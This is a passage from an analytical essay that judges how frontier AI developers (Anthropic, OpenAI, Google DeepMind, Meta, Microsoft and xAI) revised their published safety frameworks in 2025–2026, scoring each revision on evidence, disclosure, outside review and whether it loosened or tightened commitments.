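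Anthropic could also have tightened some rules regardless of what its competitors did. GovAI suggests setting minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, and requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. Neither would have slowed the company much. Anthropic's argument about competition explains why it gave up the pause, but not why it left out these rules.

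### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic published the revision during a public dispute with the US military. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published on February 15, reported that the Pentagon wanted four AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had not agreed. In the week of the revision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday to comply or risk losing a $200 million contract, according to Duffy and Eadicicco in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. Their CNN report dates the ultimatum to the day of the announcement in one passage and to the day before in another.

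Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that Anthropic's announcement didn't mention the Pentagon's pressure. A source told Duffy and Eadicicco that the policy change was unrelated to the talks, and Gizmodo relayed a similar statement that Anthropic gave the Wall Street Journal.

The rest of the record supports the denial, though one would expect a denial either way. Anthropic was holding out for two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Version 3.0 loosened neither, and dropping the promise to pause training gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and staff had seen drafts months before the ultimatum. Anthropic then refused the Pentagon's demands. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, President Trump announced on February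 27 that the government would cancel the contract, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk on March 5.

The dispute may have affected the date of publication, since the board approved the text late, but the ultimatum is a poor explanation for the revision itself.

### How close the old rules were to taking effect

Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic had waited to revise its commitments until a model was about to trigger a pause, other developers would have concluded that they could scrap their own commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. He thought a model might reach that point fairly soon. So on the pause and the higher security standards, Anthropic acted before the rules applied, which it had not done in May 2025. Zvi, who is mostly critical, agrees that this shows more integrity than silently breaking the commitments later.

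The removal of the lower threshold for AI research raises more doubt. Anthropic had struggled since the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make the affirmative case about risk, but version 3.0 abolished both the threshold and the requirement. GovAI notes that Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis, which softens the change. Still, an outsider wary of late revisions should examine this change most closely, and Anthropic's general argument about competition does little to explain it.

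The public had no chance to comment on the revision before it took effect. Karnofsky says the old policy distorted the company's safety work every day, so delay would have prolonged the distortion. But a month for public comment would have added little to a year of drafting.

Anthropic also only partly met the heavier burden of proof for loosening a commitment. In the terms of the earlier calculation, it argued that K, the loss from keeping an unneeded pause commitment, was large because the public would miss out on the company's safety research. It argued that H, the harm from dropping a needed one, was small because competitors would build dangerous models anyway. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Duffy and Eadicicco). Both estimates rest on predictions about other companies, and Anthropic published no attempt to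 measure K or H.

Karnofsky's position is less absolute than Kaplan's. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances and has a private document about what they might be. He wouldn't turn it into a commitment, because he has little confidence that anyone could do a good job of defining the circumstances in advance. Anthropic could still have published something like it as a non-binding guide, so that outsiders could notice if the company later ignored its own advice.

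### What staff had told people about the old policy

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complains in remarks that Zvi quotes that Anthropic's employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve security against state-backed hackers.

Habryka's main written example is an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. A critic had said the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After the release of version 3.0, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

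Thomas thinks the quotation is unfair to Hubinger for that reason, but he concedes that many employees, himself included, made the commitments sound firmer than they proved to be, and he says this deserves criticism. He also accepts that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. He disputes that Anthropic used it to hold off regulation, because he understood the aim to be showing that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them. Karnofsky says Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

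People who relied on the policy would have lost less if they had known that Anthropic planned to replace it. Staff could follow those plans from early 2025, but most outsiders kept relying on the policy for another year. Before settling the new text, Anthropic could have told them that it was reconsidering its commitment to pause.

Habryka doesn't think Anthropic should have kept the old policy, though. He calls it "obviously unworkable" and says the company was right to abandon it but should answer for having made the promise. He and Karnofsky therefore have fairly similar views of the old policy, but they differ over how people should react to the change. Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision by whether the changes are good, without a presumption against loosening commitments. Zvi replies that public anger was the only thing enforcing the commitments.

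Zvi has the stronger argument in this exchange. Karnofsky expects the Roadmap to work partly because the company would be embarrassed to miss its goals. That embarrassment depends on people remembering what a company said it would do and thinking less of it when it does something else.

### Where the verdict depends on the weights

GovAI defends the revision by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used its escape clause instead of pausing, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something in return. GovAI prefers the third option because it thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise on paper that one won't follow.

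That reasoning is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, which researchers at GovAI already thought likely. If there was some chance that Anthropic would have paused, the promise was worth more and dropping it was a greater loss. Zvi has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The pause in releases that Anthropic began in November 2026 may test that promise, although no commitment in version 3.0 required the pause.

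The central change can therefore pass if an observer cares most about candor, but it fails if the observer treats new evidence or outside review as essential. The dropped risk categories do badly under almost any weighting of the tests, because Anthropic gave no reason for dropping them. The shift to achievable goals does better, and would do better still if Anthropic published some record of the problems Karnofsky describes.

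Another rough question about the pause is whether Anthropic would have made the same change if keeping the commitment had no downside for the company. By its own account it probably wouldn't have, since its main objection to pausing alone is that it would fall behind. That looks like openly admitted backsliding. Anthropic's answer is that its falling behind would also hurt the public, because the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier. People who believe this will see an honest correction of a promise that would have done harm, while others will see a company that changed its promise because keeping it would have hurt its own position. The five tests can't settle whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier.

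## Would the revisions by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI pass?

Anthropic explained its February 2026 revision at length, and people still disagree about it. The other large developers have published much less. Zhu traced nine revisions by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI between February 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI explained its revision in about 2,000 words and Microsoft in fewer than 300, while xAI explained none of its four.

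| Revision | Date of new version | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | April 15, 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 18 of 42 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 8 of 32 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 of 27 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 7, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 27 of 81 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 of 21 |
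| xAI, first draft to second | February 20, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account |
| xAI | August 20, 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| xAI | December 30, 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
| xAI | June 30, 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |

The "weakened" column includes commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document.

Zhu's corpus, compiled in September 2026, contains no later version from any of the five developers. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described stricter practices, such as training frontier models without live internet access.

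### OpenAI's twelve-item changelog

The Beta version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, December 2023) required the company to score each model from low to critical in four areas of risk, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower. Under version 2, it may release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

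In its changelog, OpenAI justifies this change by calling the old method of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". The criticism is sound. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge, but someone who jailbreaks it may still get the answers. The old score could therefore make a weak safeguard look adequate. In version 2, OpenAI plans to assess each safeguard directly, for example by measuring how often expert testers get past it or how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak. But OpenAI also replaced a fixed limit on the score with a phrase that its own staff interpret.

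OpenAI openly discloses several other ways it loosened its framework. It gave safety drills lower priority because it preferred to test its safeguards continuously, and it announced the escape clause in section 4.3. It also stopped covering persuasion in the framework. The Beta had set a High threshold for a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

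OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for inclusion, which include a high bar for severe harm. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. The reason is clear, but it isn't new evidence, because OpenAI introduced the five criteria for tracking a risk in the same revision and cited no finding that models were less persuasive than it had feared. Zvi also objected to the downgrading of these risks in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Manipulation returned in OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation".

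OpenAI also moved autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive without human help, to a list of research topics. It explained that its account of how the harm would happen wasn't mature enough for full tracking. Uncertainty about a danger doesn't show that the danger is smaller, though the move may be a sensible way to divide up research.

### What OpenAI's changelog leaves out

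Zvi warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete. Zhu's count supports the warning. OpenAI fully announced 11 of the 30 cases where it weakened a commitment and 6 of the 10 where it added one.

The clearest omission from the changelog concerns outside access to models. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. Under version 2, it will work with third parties if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". None of the changelog's twelve items covers this change.

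Another omission concerns models derived from older ones. A developer can distill a model by training a smaller one on its outputs, fine-tune it with extra training for a particular purpose, or quantize it by storing its weights less precisely. OpenAI says in a footnote to version 2 that a model made in these ways from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. The exception makes this fairly reasonable, but it means that nobody has to look for a gain until someone suspects one.

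OpenAI also changed how it uses fine-tuning in its tests. In the Beta, it promised to test versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place, to see the worst that a determined person could get out of a model. In version 2, it promises to test a version that rarely refuses, and mentions fine-tuning as something to do "if the weights will be released". OpenAI describes this in the changelog as giving "more detail" on its approach, so readers wouldn't learn from that description that it had narrowed a promise.

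The Beta also required tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI dropped that trigger without listing the change, though it had a plausible reason. It explains elsewhere in version 2 that new reasoning methods can improve a model with less training than before, so a rule based on training compute might miss important gains. OpenAI could have kept the trigger and added another for those gains.

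Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticized the company for reducing its testing. The Decoder noted reports from around the same time that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke replied that the company struck "a good balance". His reply is about speed and doesn't explain why OpenAI no longer promises to test fine-tuned versions of models whose weights it doesn't release.

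Some threshold changes are also hard to find. Under the Beta, a model that let anyone make a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon was at the Critical level, where OpenAI would stop developing it unless safeguards lowered the score. In version 2, a model that helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons is at the High level, so development can continue. OpenAI says in the changelog that Critical now refers to a new kind of threat, but doesn't state this consequence. In the same revision, OpenAI made the Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach, because a model now has to find serious flaws only in many well-defended critical systems, rather than across "all software projects".

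### How OpenAI's revision does on the tests

OpenAI partly passes the test of new evidence. It describes a year of experience and research, and its argument about the old scoring method bears directly on the clause it changed. But it reports no result that would justify less outside access or less testing. Its disclosure is also partial, because it stated some important loosenings plainly and left out others.

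In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI thanked external researchers and industry peers for their insights. It published no outside opinion on the draft, so the revision fails the outside-review test.

The revision also fails the test of readiness to tighten by a wide margin. Even if all ten new commitments count as tightening, 30 of the 42 changes loosen commitments. OpenAI may have promised too much in the Beta, as often happens in first attempts, but that explanation is less convincing for outside access, which OpenAI had said it would continue.

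Version 2 of OpenAI's framework sets no higher burden of proof for loosening a commitment than for tightening one. In either case, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation through the standard process. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can decide without them, although the board can reverse the decision.

### Google DeepMind's sharpened definitions

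In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed the threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially beyond the rates of 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 covers only a model that has been used this way, compares progress with "historical rates", and drops the example.

The missing "2x" may be the least important of the three changes, though it has received the most attention. It was only an example, and Zhu's coding rules normally treat a change to an example as immaterial if the rule stays the same. The new baseline matters more because it can move. If, to use invented figures, AI progress ran at a pace of 1 from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.5 in 2025, a later pace of 2 would be double the old baseline but only a third faster than the recent one. Someone at the company could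 describe that as a normal continuation of past progress.

Dropping the word "can" may matter most. A model that could double the pace of research, but that Google had not yet used for research, would have met the old threshold and does not meet the new one. This makes the threshold a weaker guide to security, because a thief could use a stolen model for research whether or not Google had.

In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards. Some definitions may well have become sharper, but this one became less precise, because it now gives readers less to measure a model against.

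Zhu gives other examples of lost detail. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety cases through red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. In version 3.0, it said it "may" update them "if deemed necessary". The company also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" and dropped a list of what it would draw on to monitor models after release. Version 3.0 added the comparison with competitors' models that can count in favor of a release.

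Google DeepMind fully announced eight of the revision's 32 material changes, and all eight were additions or strengthenings. By Zhu's count, it didn't plainly disclose any of the 17 commitments it loosened. The revision therefore fails on disclosure, and also on evidence, because a company can hardly present evidence for loosening a clause without telling readers it did so. Google DeepMind also published no outside opinion on the draft.

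### Google DeepMind's tighter revision of April 2026

Seven months later, Google DeepMind met the test of equal readiness. In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it strengthened ten existing commitments, weakened six and added eleven. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels, a new kind of threshold alongside its existing critical ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter *Frontier Risk*, judged the revision an improvement overall, particularly because of the new levels and a higher security standard. But it found the new governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgment, with little external accountability.

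The review also notes that this was the only update Google DeepMind published without a press release. The company instead added a short note to its announcement of version 3.0 and included a list of changes in the framework. That list is the most complete of the accounts Zhu measured, with about half of the changes fully announced. Google DeepMind announced eight of the ten strengthenings but again fully announced none of the loosenings.

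Across the two revisions, Google DeepMind plainly disclosed 22 changes but none of its 23 loosenings. Zhu's coders often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partially announced, so a different coder might reclassify a few of the 23, but it would take many such changes to remove the pattern. The explanation could be innocent, such as pride in the new measures. But someone who read only the company's own accounts of its framework would think it had been getting steadily stricter since early 2025.

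### Meta's change from "Do not release"

In April 2026, Meta loosened a central rule and disclosed the change in its changelog. The response to a model at the high-risk threshold went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

The full text suggests a smaller change than the two labels do. Under version 1.1, Meta would not release a high-risk model externally but would add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that it might then release the model. Version 2 makes this explicit and adds that if tests without safeguards suggest a model has crossed the threshold, Meta won't deploy it externally without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu seems right to count the change as a weakening with a stricter element.

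Meta provides little evidence. In its changelog entry on the high-risk rule, Meta describes the change but cites no finding to support it. It could have tried to show, for instance, that its safeguards had become hard enough to remove that the company could rely on them. Without such evidence, outsiders can see that Meta is now more willing to trust its safeguards, but they can't tell whether that trust is justified.

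Meta also added 57 commitments, the most by any developer in one revision in Zhu's study, and renamed the document the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It fully announced only 15 of the 57, though a company that wanted credit for new promises would presumably advertise them. It announced a larger share of the commitments it weakened, 5 of 11. The gaps in its changelog therefore look more like incomplete record-keeping than an attempt to hide bad news.

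An earlier edit counts against Meta. By late March 2025, it had replaced its version 1.1 file with a different text under the same version number. The original framework covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Meta deleted "match or", so a model equal to the best would no longer be covered. It also changed the condition for withholding a model to refer to a "threat scenario" instead of a "catastrophic outcome". Meta published no account of either change, and because both texts were labelled version 1.1, readers could not tell from the version number which models the framework covered.

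### Microsoft's adjusted schedule

Microsoft promised in February 2025 to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. A year later it changed this to at least once every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

The reason is probably true but incomplete. The EU's Code of Practice, which appeared after Microsoft's first version, requires companies that sign it to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. A company that reviewed its framework every six months would also comply, but Microsoft reduced its commitment to the minimum. A revised regulation wouldn't count as new information under the Clean Water Act's exception either, since it isn't evidence about whether the old limit was too strict.

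Microsoft may have had a better argument that it didn't make. Its staff might have found that six months was too short for anything useful to change between reviews, much as Anthropic found that a three-month testing cycle left too little time for careful work. Such experience would at least be relevant to the clause.

The schedule is minor compared with a release rule or a capability threshold. Microsoft's bigger problem is how much of the revision its six-item changelog leaves out. Of 21 material changes, it fully announced three (one commitment weakened, one strengthened and one added) and didn't mention 13, the worst record among the companies that published any account. Microsoft left out favorable and unfavorable changes at similar rates, which suggests the changelog was careless more than slanted.

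### xAI's four unexplained revisions

xAI published five versions of its framework in less than seventeen months and, as far as Zhu could find, never explained a change. The revision between the two drafts of February 2025 contained a single material change, a weakening. In August 2025, xAI weakened its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Two days after publishing that version, it replaced the file and removed AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, from the organizations with which it said it had identified topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu didn't count the edit as material because it altered a description of past work and no commitment.

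xAI's June 2026 revision removed a rule that outsiders could check. xAI had promised to deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model says things it doesn't believe when pressured. It had also planned to add numerical limits based on other benchmarks. In the new version, xAI says it decides whether each risk is acceptable by applying acceptance criteria with a margin of security.

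xAI could make a reasonable case for abandoning the old limit, which offered little protection because a model could lie in 49 percent of the test cases and still pass. A benchmark of lying under pressure also measures only a small part of what could go wrong with a powerful model. xAI might have decided that a broader assessment would be safer, or it might have rewritten the passage to suit European regulators, whose vocabulary the new text resembles.

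But a poor limit is usually a reason to set a better one, such as 10 percent, and to keep the promise to add others. Anyone able to run the benchmark could have shown that xAI had broken the old rule, but outsiders have no comparable way to show that xAI is wrong to call a risk acceptable.

California's SB-53 had been in force for six months when xAI published this version. If the law applies to xAI and this document, the company had until July 30 to publish a justification for any material modification. Zhu found no account of the revision and draws no conclusion about whether xAI complied.

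xAI's silence wasn't limited to loosening. Over the four revisions it weakened 43 commitments, strengthened 23 and added 22, and it publicized none of them. In December 2025 it strengthened three and weakened only one. A company trying to manage its reputation would probably have mentioned that. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, though it doesn't help anyone who relied on the commitments that went.

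### An open loosening and an unexplained one

Meta and xAI each changed a rule about when they may deploy a model, and neither published good evidence for the change. Meta's rule was more important because it concerned models that could significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, so Meta's change may be more worrying on substance alone.

Meta nevertheless left its readers in a better position than xAI did. They can ask what its "strong additional evidence" would be and look for it the next time Meta releases a model near the threshold. Meta has also told customers and lawmakers who had relied on "Do not release" that they no longer can. Before asking xAI for its reasons, a reader would have had to save the December version, compare it with the one from June and notice that a number had disappeared.

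A company can also draw more criticism for announcing a change than for making it silently. Journalists can quote "Do not release" and "Deploy with mitigations" side by side, while a number removed without notice from a long document is harder to report on. If critics respond only to the changes that companies announce, the companies will learn to announce fewer. An outsider should therefore never rate an unexplained loosening above an explained one merely because it offers no bad argument to attack.

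For the same reason, a company that publishes nothing should fail the evidence test rather than be marked "cannot tell". The test's first question is whether the developer has published its evidence, and xAI hasn't, so it fails. xAI might have excellent evidence in private, and it could change the result by publishing it.

A company also shouldn't get credit for a whole revision because it was open about one clause. Meta's changelog omits 34 of the 81 changes, and OpenAI explained its decision on persuasion at some length but dropped a promise to outside researchers without comment in the same document.

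### Scoring the nine revisions

The scores in the table follow these rules:

- **New evidence:** a revision passes if the developer published a new and relevant finding for its main loosenings. An argument from experience earns a partial mark.
- **Published reasons:** a pass requires reasons and a nearly complete account of the changes. A developer that fully announced at least a third of them gets a partial mark, which Meta reaches exactly.
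- **Outside review:** a pass requires a published opinion from outsiders on the draft.
- **Readiness to tighten:** a revision passes if the developer strengthened at least as many existing commitments as it weakened. It earns a partial mark if it needs its new commitments to make up the difference.
- **Heavier burden:** a pass requires a stricter standard for loosening than for tightening.

All three passes are on the test of readiness to tighten, and they depend on counting every commitment equally. An observer who thought Meta's release rule mattered more than dozens of new commitments would score Meta's revision lower. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 narrowly fails the same test because it loosened 17 commitments and strengthened or added 15.

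OpenAI's failing mark in the last column is harsh, because it fails for having published its procedure for changing the framework. The public record doesn't show what standard of proof the other companies applied to their revisions.

| Revision | New evidence | Published reasons | Outside review | Readiness to tighten | Heavier burden for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Partial | Partial | Fail | Fail | Fail |
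| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Cannot tell |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Fail | Partial | Fail | Pass | Cannot tell |
| Meta, version 2 | Fail | Partial | Fail | Pass | Cannot tell |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partial | Cannot tell |
| xAI, February 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Cannot tell (one change) | Cannot tell |
| xAI, August 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partial | Cannot tell |
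| xAI, December 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Cannot tell |
| xAI, June 2026 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Cannot tell |
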